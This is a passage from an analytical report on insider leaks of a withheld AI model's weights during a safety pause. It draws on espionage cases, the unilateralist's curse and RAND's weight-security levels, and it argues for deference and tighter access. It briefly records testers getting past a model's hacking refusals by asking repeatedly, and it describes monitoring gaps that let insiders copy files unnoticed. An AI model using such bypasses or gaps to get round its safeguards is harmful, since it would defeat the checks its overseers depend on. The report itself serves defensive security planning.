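"They will get there anyway" also leaves out the time in between. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders who have the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. A few months can matter a great deal. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. A stronger open model would put more pressure on the people who distribute updates. A pause that lasts only until rivals catch up can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time to fix weaknesses.

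A rival that builds its own model may also keep it closed, with filters and account checks. A leaked copy has only its trained refusals, which can fail even if nobody removes them. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times.

Leaking on these grounds is also hard to justify whether rivals are close behind or far behind. If they are only weeks away, the public will soon have the capability anyway and a leak gains very little, while if they are a year away, the pause delays the capability by a year and is far from futile. The argument is strongest against a long pause by one company acting alone. An employee who finds it convincing has good reason to press for a shorter pause, or for an agreement that also binds competitors, and a leak would achieve neither.

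### Theodore Hall

Neither belief has led to a publicly known leak of a withheld model, but fear of monopoly led one insider, Theodore Hall, to give away atomic bomb secrets, which were far more closely guarded. Hall was 18 when he arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in January 1944. By that summer the German army was retreating, and he grew concerned that the bomb's real target would be the Soviet Union, then an American ally, according to The Nation.

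Late that year Hall wrote down the principle of implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it can sustain a chain reaction. He gave the paper to a former roommate, who took it to a Soviet officer in New York. The Spokesman-Review's *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* recounts that Hall passed on more details twice in 1945. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

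In a 1997 statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke 'Monopoly' in 1944*, he wrote that he had worried about an American monopoly of atomic weapons if a depression followed the war. He said he had "anticipated a very limited contact" and had meant only to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed.

In *Why spy?* (2015), the historian Alex Wellerstein is sceptical of this account. He points out that a balance of power was an easier justification to give in 1997 than in 1944, and he suspects that ego played a large part, imagining Hall as a brilliant 19-year-old who thought he knew better than everyone else. The journalist Dave Lindorff is much more sympathetic, and the subtitle of his book suggests that Hall "may have saved the world" (WHYY, *Atomic Angst and the Teenage Spy*). Nobody can test that claim. The United States did not use its four-year nuclear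 monopoly to start a preventive war, although Hall could not have known in 1944 that it wouldn't.

Hall resembled the kind of insider who should worry a developer. He was talented and trusted, and he was working on the secret himself. He thought his employer's exclusive control was a danger to the world, and he decided alone what to do about it. Some of his senior colleagues had similar fears and acted openly. Joseph Rotblat resigned, and Niels Bohr tried to persuade President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet government about the project. Security officers at Los Alamos listened to telephone calls and read the post, yet Wellerstein notes that they caught none of the spies there. Hall had expected to make only a single brief contact. An insider might likewise begin by telling an outsider something harmless about a withheld model and find it difficult to stop.

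Hall's leak differs from a leak of model weights in what the recipient gets. Hall gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but Wellerstein explains that most of the work of making one lies in producing the plutonium or enriched uranium. Soviet scientists had to work out most of that themselves, and they tested their first bomb in August 1949, almost five years after Hall's first paper. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) cites estimates that all the scientists who passed on secrets saved the Soviet programme about two years between them. Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the saving, because the Soviets repeated the work independently. Model weights are the finished product, and Presser and others were running LLaMA within days of its leak.

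Hall's justification also depends on his having given the secret to one government. Two states with atomic bombs may deter each other, because each knows whom to retaliate against. A public leak of a model that can break into computer systems would also arm criminals whom nobody can identify, so the threat of retaliation does little to restrain them. An insider who secretly passed weights to one foreign government would be closer to Hall's position, but that government would have a working model at once, without the years of industrial work that would give others time to respond.

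## Recognising money, career and grievance as motives

A pause can cost staff money, hold up their careers and leave some of them angry with their managers. Any of these, like conviction, could lead someone to leak a withheld model. Someone who wants money or a better job has reason to take the weights secretly to one buyer or employer, while someone who wants to hurt the company may prefer to release them publicly.

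### What a pause can cost the staff

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or share options, which vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. A pause can delay income from a new model, lower the price investors will pay for shares, and lead a private company to postpone a sale in which staff could have cashed in their shares. When the share price falls, the gain from options falls by a larger percentage. For example, an employee with an option to buy shares at $100 would gain $50 per share if the price were $150. If a pause cut the price to $120, the gain would be only $20, so a 20% fall in the share price would reduce the employee's gain by 60%.

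A public leak would make that loss worse. Customers would have less reason to pay for a model that anyone can download, and the leaker's own shares would fall with everyone else's. An employee worried about equity has reason to argue against the pause, or to sell their shares and leave, but not to publish the weights. They could, however, profit from a secret sale, because a buyer will pay more for a model that nobody else has, and the seller's shares keep their value as long as the developer doesn't find out.

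Researchers may also lose the chance to publish during a pause. Their reputations depend on being first, and they may have to hold back a result while a competitor publishes something similar. What they can publish depends on the developer. OpenAI, for example, published Astra's mathematical results before releasing the model, but papers on how a withheld model works or was trained are more likely to stay internal. Leaking the weights would do little for a researcher's career, because an anonymous leaker gets no credit and few laboratories would hire a known one.

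Moving to a competitor that is still training models would do much more for an insider's career. Most people who change jobs take only what they know, but a few may take files to impress a new employer or continue a project. A rival at the same level would probably learn more from training code and research notes than from weights, and it would run a serious legal risk by using a model that its competitor could recognise. A weaker company or a foreign government would gain far more from the weights.

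An insider who leaks out of resentment does not need a buyer or a new employer. A pause overrules people who may have spent years on the model, and tighter security may then shut some of them out of their own work. A leak that lowers the company's value would deter a shareholder, but the loss is part of the attraction for someone who wants to punish the company.

### What motivated American spies

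The largest body of evidence on these motives comes from espionage cases. PERSEREC, the US Defense Department's research centre on personnel security, has collected them for some 30 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) uses published sources to analyse 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Researchers recorded every motive they found for each person and identified the main one. The table covers the 67 people who began in 1990 or later.

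| Motive | People for whom it was the main motive | People who had it at all |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 25 | 37 |
| Divided loyalties | 24 | 30 |
| Disgruntlement | 10 | 20 |
| Ingratiation (wanting to please someone) | 7 | 22 |
| Recognition or ego | 1 | 18 |
| Thrills | 0 | 5 |
| Coercion | 0 | 2 |

Money was the main motive for 37% of the recent group, down from 63% of those who began in the 1980s. The summary of Herbig's study gives 28%, but that is money's share of the 134 motives recorded. Money was at least part of the motive for 55% of the people.

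Money was the sole motive for just seven of the 67, and disgruntlement for two. Herbig defines disgruntlement as feelings of betrayal, disappointment or resentment, usually over treatment at work. It was present in twice as many cases as it was the main motive, so a grievance seems to add to other reasons more often than it is enough by itself. Divided loyalties can mean commitment to a cause as well as to another country, so that category is the closest to the convictions about openness or monopoly that an AI employee might hold. Managers may be wrong to ask whether a dissenter is principled or merely bitter, because someone can easily be both.

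Herbig found that 68% of the recent offenders received no payment, but this does not mean that they were indifferent to money. Since 1947, the authorities had caught about half of the unpaid offenders before they could hand anything over. Another quarter had acted out of ideology or loyalty and had not asked for money. Sixty percent of the recent offenders volunteered without being approached by a recruiter, so a developer that watches only for foreign agents courting its staff would miss most people like them.

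These figures probably overstate how much money would matter in a public leak. In 78% of the recent cases the offence was classic espionage, in which someone passes protected national security information to a foreign government, which can pay for it. The study also covers only people whom the authorities identified. Herbig acknowledges that ranking their motives was subjective, and spies who are caught tend to describe their own motives favourably. More importantly for a developer, the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many people had the same debts and grudges but did nothing.

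### The critical path

Motives explain little about timing. In a 2015 article in the CIA's journal, Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, describe how a troubled employee becomes a dangerous one. They drew on studies of spies, saboteurs and violent employees, and found that the same kinds of factor tended to build up in roughly the same order:

1. **Personal predispositions.** The person arrives with a vulnerability, such as a disorder that affects judgement, great difficulty in getting on with others, a history of breaking rules, or ties to people with hostile interests.
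2. **Stressors.** Something then puts the person under strain. It may be personal, such as a death in the family, or it may concern work or money. A pause could add a cancelled project or a fall in the value of shares.
3. **Concerning behaviours.** The strain begins to show in arguments, absences, security violations or other conduct that colleagues notice.
4. **Problematic organisational responses.** Managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly, or react so harshly that they make matters worse.

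A hostile act may follow, usually after some preparation. Shaw and Sellers stress that very few employees show all four factors, and that good management or other circumstances can take someone off the path at any stage.

Employers have the most direct control over the fourth step. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for spying on executives' messages. Several years later he hacked the company, and said he did it because security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated him. The US Army, by contrast, did too little about Chelsea Manning, the soldier who gave a huge number of classified documents to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked material. After a violent episode and a demotion, the Army took away Manning's weapon but not her access to secret files.

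The figures in the article are less useful for prediction than they sound. Shaw and Sellers cite an unpublished 2010 study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work, such as a poor performance review or a conflict with a colleague, before giving a foreign government protected information. But most employees have experiences like these. If, for illustration, 80% of those who never spied had one over a similar period, learning that an employee had one would raise the estimated risk by a factor of 0.92 ÷ 0.80, or 1.15. A risk of 1 in 10,000 would become 1.15 in 10,000, which would not justify treating anyone as a suspect.

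Shaw and Sellers write that the ability to predict who will do harm is "not well established". They offer the model for assessing employees who have already caused concern, and it suits that purpose better than screening a whole workforce. They also claim, less cautiously, that "normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts". This claim fits Theodore Hall poorly, because the best-documented thing about him is a political judgement. A calm employee who has concluded that a pause is wrong might show none of the early signs.

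### Three engineers at AI companies

Recent cases in the AI industry look more like business disputes and espionage than protest. None is known to have involved a model's weights, and only one has led to a conviction for taking secrets.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. While still employed at Google, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software in its AI data centres to a personal account. Prosecutors showed that he was meanwhile in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and that he later set up his own company in China. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, so the verdict establishes more than ambition. Still, the plainest explanation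 of his conduct is that he was pursuing a career in which Google's secrets would have been very useful.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued its former employee Xuechen Li in August 2025, claiming that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. It also claimed that he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares. If so, he had cashed out much of his stake and had less to lose from any harm to the company. However, the complaint gives only xAI's account, and selling shares before changing jobs is ordinary.

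The third case involves OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer, for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI dismissed him, according to the Associated Press' *Employee Arrested After Listening Device Found in OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty. The charge concerns intercepting conversations and carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI said it had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

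Prosecutors suggest that the former OpenAI engineer had a connection with Saudi Arabia. The Hacker News' *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (2026) quotes a court filing alleging that a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI initiative there. He allegedly agreed that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did, but said he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. The filing also describes a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. A judge ordered him detained before trial, which is not a finding of guilt.

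His motive remains unproved, and nothing made public ties it to the pause. The alleged contacts ran throughout 2025 and 2026, so they began long before OpenAI halted any training. If he did make the remark about stock, it illustrates how vesting, which companies use to keep people, works on those who have already decided to leave as well as on those who are content. With a base salary of $385,000, he would also not have fit the usual picture of a spy in debt.

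### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

The clearest example of a grievance leading to a public leak is the case of Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer who stole a large archive of the agency's hacking tools in 2016 and gave it to WikiLeaks. His leak resembles a leak of model weights more than most famous leaks do, because the archive contained mainly tools, not evidence that officials had broken the law.

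In 2012, Schulte joined the part of the CIA that builds such tools. He fell out with another developer, and in late March 2016 managers moved him to a different branch. *United States v. Joshua Schulte* (2024), a letter to the judge before sentencing from his lawyer at the Law Firm of César de Castro, summarises the government's theory that he was upset because supervisors had transferred him instead of taking his accusations against the colleague seriously.

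The dispute that followed was over a small loss of access. According to the prosecution's closing speech in the trial transcript of *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (U.S. District Court, Southern District of New York, 2022), Schulte discovered on 14 April that he was no longer an administrator of a shared code library that belonged to his old branch. He could still read and use the code, but colleagues would now have to review his changes. He asked for the role back and was refused four times, the last time by his boss's boss. Minutes later he used his wider administrator powers to restore it himself.

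The CIA responded that weekend by removing those wider powers from all the branch's developers. On Monday 18 April it warned Schulte in writing not to restore any rights it had taken away. He complained that his permissions had disappeared overnight without anyone telling him. He also falsely assured the agency that he had no administrator access left. On 20 April, six days after the argument about the library, he copied the backups of the tool archive.

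The prosecutor told the jury that Schulte had begun looking for a route to the backups on 15 April, before he knew that he would lose his administrator powers. If so, the transfer and the refusals mattered more than the warning in provoking him. The agency had good reason to remove his access, but it failed to remove all of it.

### Nearly eleven months without an alarm

Schulte resigned in November 2016. The CIA learned of the theft only when WikiLeaks began publishing the material, which it called Vault 7, on 7 March 2017. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an internal review from which Senator Ron Wyden later published heavily redacted excerpts, explains why. The network did not monitor users or keep an adequate record of activity on its servers, and developers shared administrator passwords. The reviewers could not establish how much was taken, and estimated between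 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. They wrote that if a hostile state had received the files and not published them, "we might still be unaware of the loss".

The review also found that the agency had missed warning signs about "a person or persons" with access to secrets, or had failed to coordinate its response to them. Medical staff, human resources, security and line managers did not always share what they knew. Yet Schulte had shown his discontent by openly defying his supervisors, and the CIA had put its concern in writing two days before the theft. His case closely follows the critical path from the second step onwards, but the people who saw his behaviour appear to have treated each incident as a dispute about permissions.

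The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* puts the cost of the leak at hundreds of millions of dollars, and prosecutors told the jury that the CIA had to shelve and rewrite tools and close down operations. The leak could have done more harm. By October 2017 WikiLeaks had published descriptions and manuals for 35 tools but only limited source code, and the CIA's reviewers thought, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks had never obtained the folder of finished tools. A leak of model weights would not be limited in this way, because the weights are already the finished product.

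Exposure also makes a hacking tool less useful, because software companies can fix the flaws it exploits. But a model that finds new flaws would remain dangerous after those fixes.

### Was it revenge?

A jury found that Schulte took the files and sent them to WikiLeaks, but it did not have to decide why. The prosecutor attributed the theft to "ego" and "anger" but reminded the jurors that motive was not an element of any of the offences. Schulte, who represented himself at that trial, denied everything. He argued that the CIA had made him a "patsy" because of his earlier trouble with management, Courthouse News reported. His lawyer still maintained his innocence in a 2024 letter.

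That verdict took two trials. In March 2020 the first jury convicted him only of contempt of court and lying to the FBI, and could not agree on the main charges. In July 2022 the second jury convicted him of espionage and computer hacking. The judge later threw out an obstruction charge but upheld nearly everything else, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). A third jury convicted him in 2023 over images of child sexual abuse found on his computer.

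In February 2024 the judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years, most of it for the leak, according to Fortune (2024). RCFP, a press-freedom organisation, called it the longest sentence yet for disclosing defence secrets outside traditional spying. The government had asked for life, arguing that he had meant to harm the United States and so belonged with spies like Aldrich Ames, who sold secrets to Russia, and not with people who leak a little to the press from "a misguided sense of the public interest" (quoted in emptywheel's *Claiming Josh Schulte's Leaks Cost CIA 100s of Millions*, 2024).

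On the public evidence, revenge best explains the theft. It came within days of the quarrel, and no record from that time shows him objecting to what the tools were for. The political language came later, in jail in 2018, when he planned what he called an "information war" against the government, sent classified details to a reporter, and wrote in a journal that he would close embassies and end American "occupation" around the world. An insider who leaks a withheld model out of anger might likewise claim afterwards to have acted for openness, and the developer would struggle to disprove it. An insider's words and actions before the leak are better evidence of motive than any manifesto published after it.

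## Estimating how the risk grows with the number of people who have access

Motives rarely identify a leaker beforehand, so the risk is easier to estimate for everyone with access as a group. The simplest estimate uses only the number of people and the chance that a given person will leak.

### The chance of at least one leak

Suppose that N people have access, that each has the same probability p of leaking the weights within a year, and that they decide independently. One person refrains with probability 1 − p. All of them refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is:

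1 − (1 − p)^N

If each person independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 1% for 10 people, 9.5% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. At first the risk grows almost in proportion to the number of people. It grows more slowly in a large group because in some years two or more people would leak, and this calculation counts such a year only once.

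The risk depends as much on how long people have access as on how many people have it. For periods other than a year, N becomes the number of person-years of access. With the same p, if 100 people had access for 27 days, the time between OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra and the model's release, the risk would be 0.7%. If the developer withheld the model for five years and 100 people had access throughout, the risk would be 39%.

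People also differ in how likely they are to leak the weights. If 99 people each have a risk of 1 in 10,000 and one more has a risk of 1 in 20, the chance that at least one of them leaks is 5.9%, and nearly all of it comes from that one person. Revoking access for a few dozen of the others would hardly reduce the risk, but the developer seldom knows who the high-risk person is.

### What could put limits on p

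The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. Nobody has measured p for staff who guard a withheld model, and a record without leaks puts only a loose upper limit on it. The chance of n person-years passing without a leak is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3 ÷ n. A developer with 1,000 leak-free person-years can therefore rule out only values of p above about 3 in 1,000 at the 5% level, and would need about 30,000 to rule out values above 1 in 10,000. Even then, a leak to a foreign government might have gone unnoticed, and a clean record with ordinary unreleased models is weak evidence about p during a pause that staff resent.

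For a rough comparison with other kinds of secret, the last two columns apply values of p from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) to a group guarding a model for one year. Grimes used a very similar formula to argue that large conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon be exposed. He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had reached a 50% chance of exposure by the time it came out.

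| Secret | People he counted | Years until exposure | p per year | Risk with 100 people | Risk with 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| The Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| Unsound forensic tests at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 2.4% | 22% |

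Grimes meant these as low estimates. For PRISM, he counted the whole staff of the National Security Agency, although far fewer people would have known about it. Overcounting makes each person look less likely to leak. But he used only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to leak than they are. All three leakers also thought they were exposing something wrong. An employee who merely thinks a pause is too cautious has a weaker reason to take the same risk.

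The illustrative 1 in 1,000 is about four times his highest value, so it may be too pessimistic. But the values in the table differ by a factor of 60, so no developer could use them to show that a long access list is safe. The formula is more useful for comparing two lists. As long as the risk is small, a list twice as long carries about twice the risk, whatever p is.

### The unilateralist's curse

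Some people would leak for money or revenge, but p can be well above zero even in a group whose members all want what is best for everyone. When any one member of a group can act alone, the act happens more often than it should, because the member most optimistic about it decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe this problem, the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is the design of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew in the late 1970s and had all chosen to keep secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed the secrecy itself was harmful, so they pieced the design together and published it.

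In the model, releasing something has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each person's estimate is V plus a random error, and people act if their estimate is above zero. If V is negative, a person acts wrongly only when their error is greater than −V. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that at least one of N people acts is again 1 − (1 − p)^N.

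Suppose that people's errors in estimating the value of a leak are independent and normally distributed, and that the leak's true value is two standard deviations below zero. A well-meaning person would then mistakenly judge the leak to be good 2.3% of the time. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is 21% in a group of 10 and 90% in a group of 100. Nobody in the group is biased, and the average of 100 estimates would be close to the truth. But the largest overestimate among 100 people is typically about 2.5 standard deviations, which is enough to make a clearly harmful leak look mildly good to one person.

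| True value of a leak, in standard deviations | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 82% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| −2 | 2.3% | 21% | 90% | Almost 100% |
| −3 | 0.13% | 1.3% | 13% | 74% |
| −4 | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Moving from −1 to −2 lowers the risk as much as making the list about 7 times shorter. Moving from −2 to −3 is equivalent to making it about 17 times shorter, and moving from −3 to −4, about 43 times. A leak can be lower in the table because it would do more harm or because people judge the harm more accurately. If better evidence halved the size of everyone's errors, a leak at −2 would move to −4, and the risk with 100 people would fall from 90% to 0.3%. This is a strong reason to show staff the test results behind a pause, unless the results would make the danger easier to copy.

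These figures are for a single decision, not for a year, and people may decide again after a new model or a new test result. They also assume that the developer is right to withhold the model. If release would do good, the optimists are correct, but the calculation cannot determine whether it would.

### Why real staff leak less than the model predicts

No leak of this kind is publicly known. If a 90% risk were realistic, withheld models would leak constantly, so at least one of the assumptions must be too pessimistic.

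The most doubtful assumption is that people err independently. Colleagues read the same test results and talk to one another, so they tend to make similar errors. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, the risk with 100 people at −2 falls from 90% to about 38%. If they all make the same error, the risk is 2.3% regardless of how many people there are. But when a shared error points towards release, many people will be too optimistic at once. They may also reassure one another, although colleagues who got their opinion from the same source provide little more evidence than one of them would.

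Believing that a release would be good is also very different from carrying it out. If only one in 100 people who believe this would act on it, p falls from 2.3% to 0.023%, and the risk with 100 independent people falls from 90% to 2.2%. Nobody knows the true fraction, but loyalty, friendships at work, a dislike of breaking promises and fear of prison presumably all lower it.

Punishment may deter some people less than others. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) models an authority that imposes the same penalty on any dissent it catches above a certain level. People in the model do best either by dissenting just short of that level or by accepting the punishment and dissenting as much as they want. A threat of dismissal could therefore keep most dissenters to permitted complaints but do little to moderate the boldest. If a developer punished a minor breach as harshly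 as a leak of the weights, someone who had already committed the minor breach would have less reason to stop there.

The model also leaves out people who do not care about the common good. Someone who sells the weights is not acting on a mistaken estimate of the benefits to humanity, so better evidence or an appeal to humility would not change their mind. The risk from such people has to be added to the figures in the second table.

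In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often contain the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule can safely pass it on because later trials exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he describes future AI as all three. A leak of model weights would also bypass the kind of later checks that make it safe for drug researchers to be optimistic.

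### Experiments

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) tested the unilateralist's curse in eight experiments with 1,518 people. Elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges responded to scenarios, while members of the public played games for money. In each case, participants had the same goal but different information about how to reach it.

*Unilateralist*, by Baldava, is a computer simulation of one of the games. A prize is in box A or box B, and the group opens A unless at least one player insists on B. Each player receives a private hint that is between 51% and 100% reliable, and decides in advance how reliable a hint must be to insist on B. If everyone sets that threshold at 75% and the prize is in A, a single player will wrongly insist on B about 6% of the time, but a group of ten will open the wrong box nearly half the time. Players in larger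 groups should therefore require much more reliable hints.

Lewis and colleagues found that people were not cautious enough. They often acted when their own information only slightly favored acting, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, so they sometimes held back from an act that seemed good. The lack of caution usually had the stronger effect, but the dislike of sole responsibility reduced the excess action when few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

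That is encouraging for a developer that gives access to only a few people and tells them what is at risk. However, nobody in these experiments faced a prison sentence or had spent years building the thing at stake. A leaker who expects to remain anonymous may also worry less about responsibility than the players did.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning people who can act alone should be less willing to do so, by enough to offset the group's excess likelihood of acting. They call this the principle of conformity and suggest three ways to follow it.

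The most obvious way to settle the disagreement is to share information and reasoning before anyone acts, but this doesn't always work, and the information may itself be dangerous to spread. An insider who mentioned considering a leak would also alarm colleagues and might lose access. The insider can still argue openly that the pause is wrong, which would raise most of the same considerations.

An insider who cannot consult anyone can still correct their own estimate of a leak's value. Sensible bidders at an auction offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is usually the person who has overvalued it most. An insider who favours a leak should likewise consider that if they are the only one of 100 colleagues who does, they are most likely mistaken. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high each person's estimate of an action's value should be before they act, in a case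 where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The best threshold is 0.54 when two people can act and 1 when four can. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* uses game theory to reach a similar conclusion. In its equilibrium, people who favour publishing a risky paper do so only some of the time.

Few people can do such calculations about a real decision, so under the third remedy they change only their behaviour. They may still believe the group is wrong, but they should defer to it or, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought". They could defer to an existing law or institution, hold a majority vote, or act only if they honestly believe a majority would agree. In the worked case at −2, at least one of five people wrongly favours release 11% of the time, but a majority of the five does so only about 0.01% of the time.

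*Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a formal model of how companies combine their managers' preferences, likewise finds that a group is far more likely to accept a risky bet when one member's approval is enough than when everyone must agree. Conversely, if any one of 100 employees could veto a release, the developer would withhold too many safe models.

Biologists once maintained a pause through deference. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they had discussed its safety. Any laboratory could have carried on, but the moratorium held until February 1975, when attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

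It is less clear who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a poll of only those able to act may favour action, because people who thought it a bad idea may never have acquired the ability to act. This could easily happen at an AI company, where those most worried about a model may have resigned or declined to work on it. Such a poll would also exclude almost everyone the model might harm, because they are outside the company.

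### Would deference silence people who are right?

Bostrom and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, using the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who in 1971 leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history that showed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most of the people with access presumably thought he should not leak them, so he would have kept them secret if he had deferred to an imagined vote among those people. Bostrom and colleagues also concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm over history.

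"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" replies that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that a vote including the wider public might have supported Ellsberg. It adds that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have offset that bias. Scientists now win prizes for originality, so the same excess of boldness could do more harm.

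*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a blog post, argues that this opposite bias persists because people still conform, stay loyal to their friends and fear punishment, and that a general rule of deference would be one more obstacle to progress. Its examples of people who were right to act alone include Harriet Tubman, who helped enslaved people escape, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. The post concludes that those who want caution should argue from specific harms.

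This is a persuasive criticism of deference in general. It has less force against deference over withheld weights, because the post accepts that sharing weapons technology requires particular caution, though it treats well-meaning people acting alone as a minor part of that danger. Also, Ellsberg's colleagues were poor judges of his leak because some of them were responsible for the conduct it exposed. A developer's managers may have a similar conflict of interest if they are hiding wrongdoing, but an employee can report it without publishing a model. Under the principle, dissenters can still argue against the pause as forcefully as they like.

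A dissenter could fairly reply that the unilateralist's curse also applies to developers. If several companies can each release a dangerous model, the most optimistic company decides for everyone. That is a good argument for an agreement among developers, but letting every employee release a model would only increase the number of people who could make the mistake.

### Connor Leahy and GPT-2

Connor Leahy publicly planned to overrule a developer's decision, then changed his mind. In 2019 OpenAI was withholding the full version of its text generator GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights. Leahy, then a student, trained a model of the same size using free computing power from Google. He announced that he would publish it on 1 July and explained his reasons at length, but asked anyone who disagreed to persuade him.

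Many people replied to Leahy, and perhaps most of them supported publication. Researchers from OpenAI talked to him for an hour and treated him with respect, but he remained unconvinced. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, then argued instead that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that by then researchers would need to be in the habit of respecting one another's safety concerns. On 13 June, in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy (2019) announced that he would not release the model, though he still stood by most of what he had said about GPT-2 itself.

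He had also overestimated his own model. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI and assumed the result would be about as good, but on one standard test of predicting words, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his copy scored 109.47. In an *Addendum* to the announcement, he admitted several beginner's errors, including letting test data mix with training data. OpenAI helped him learn how weak the model was, and he would not have had that help if he had published it before talking to them.

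Leahy's decision is a good example of complying while still disagreeing, but complying was easier for him than it would be for an insider. He had made the weights himself, so he could discuss his plan openly without breaking a contract or losing his access. The stakes also turned out to be low, since by 2024 anyone could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch for around $20, according to *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024).

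Although he held back, two master's students with no experience in language modelling also replicated GPT-2 and published their model. They reasoned in *OpenGPT-2* that a great many people could replicate GPT-2, and that such models were the best available way to detect machine-written text.

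## Deciding who keeps access to the weights, and in what form

In the leak formula, the number of people should include everyone who could copy the weights without help. A developer can make that number much smaller without changing anyone's opinion of the pause, and often without stopping people from using the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gives the most detailed public guidance on how to do this and draws on interviews with 32 experts on AI, computer security and insider threats.

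### The five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by skill and resources, then listed the protections a developer would need against each group. Each level of protection includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders |
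| 4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For a pause, the important step is from level 2 to level 3, which is the first level meant to stop a disgruntled employee. Level 2 measures mostly protect against outsiders, and the whole development team may still have access to the weights. RAND doesn't include insiders among the threats level 2 is designed to stop, and it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

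In a February 2024 talk, Jeffrey Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most AI companies were between levels 2 and 3 (*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*). That guess is old, and he added that Anthropic's security team was about to double. But a developer between those levels could have good defences against hackers and weak ones against its own engineers.

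RAND's security levels rest on expert judgement, and nobody has tested them against real leaks. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2, argued over details of level 3, and disagreed more deeply about the top two. RAND offers its lists as a guide for security teams, not as a compliance standard.

### List every copy, including partners' copies

Access limits protect only the copies a developer knows about, so one forgotten copy can undo otherwise thorough security. RAND considers five places where a model needs protection: training systems, research systems, the developer's internal service, its public service, and any outside organisation that runs the model itself. Checking each place should reveal most of the snapshots, quantised copies and versions without safeguards that the developer also has to protect during a pause. Backups belong on the list too, since Schulte took the CIA's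 tools from backups.

At level 2, researchers may still make working copies on other company servers if the company blocks or regularly searches for copies that break its rules. At level 3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places, and staff cannot add another. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each new full copy, and the company records it. This prevents an employee from keeping a private working copy that everyone else has forgotten.

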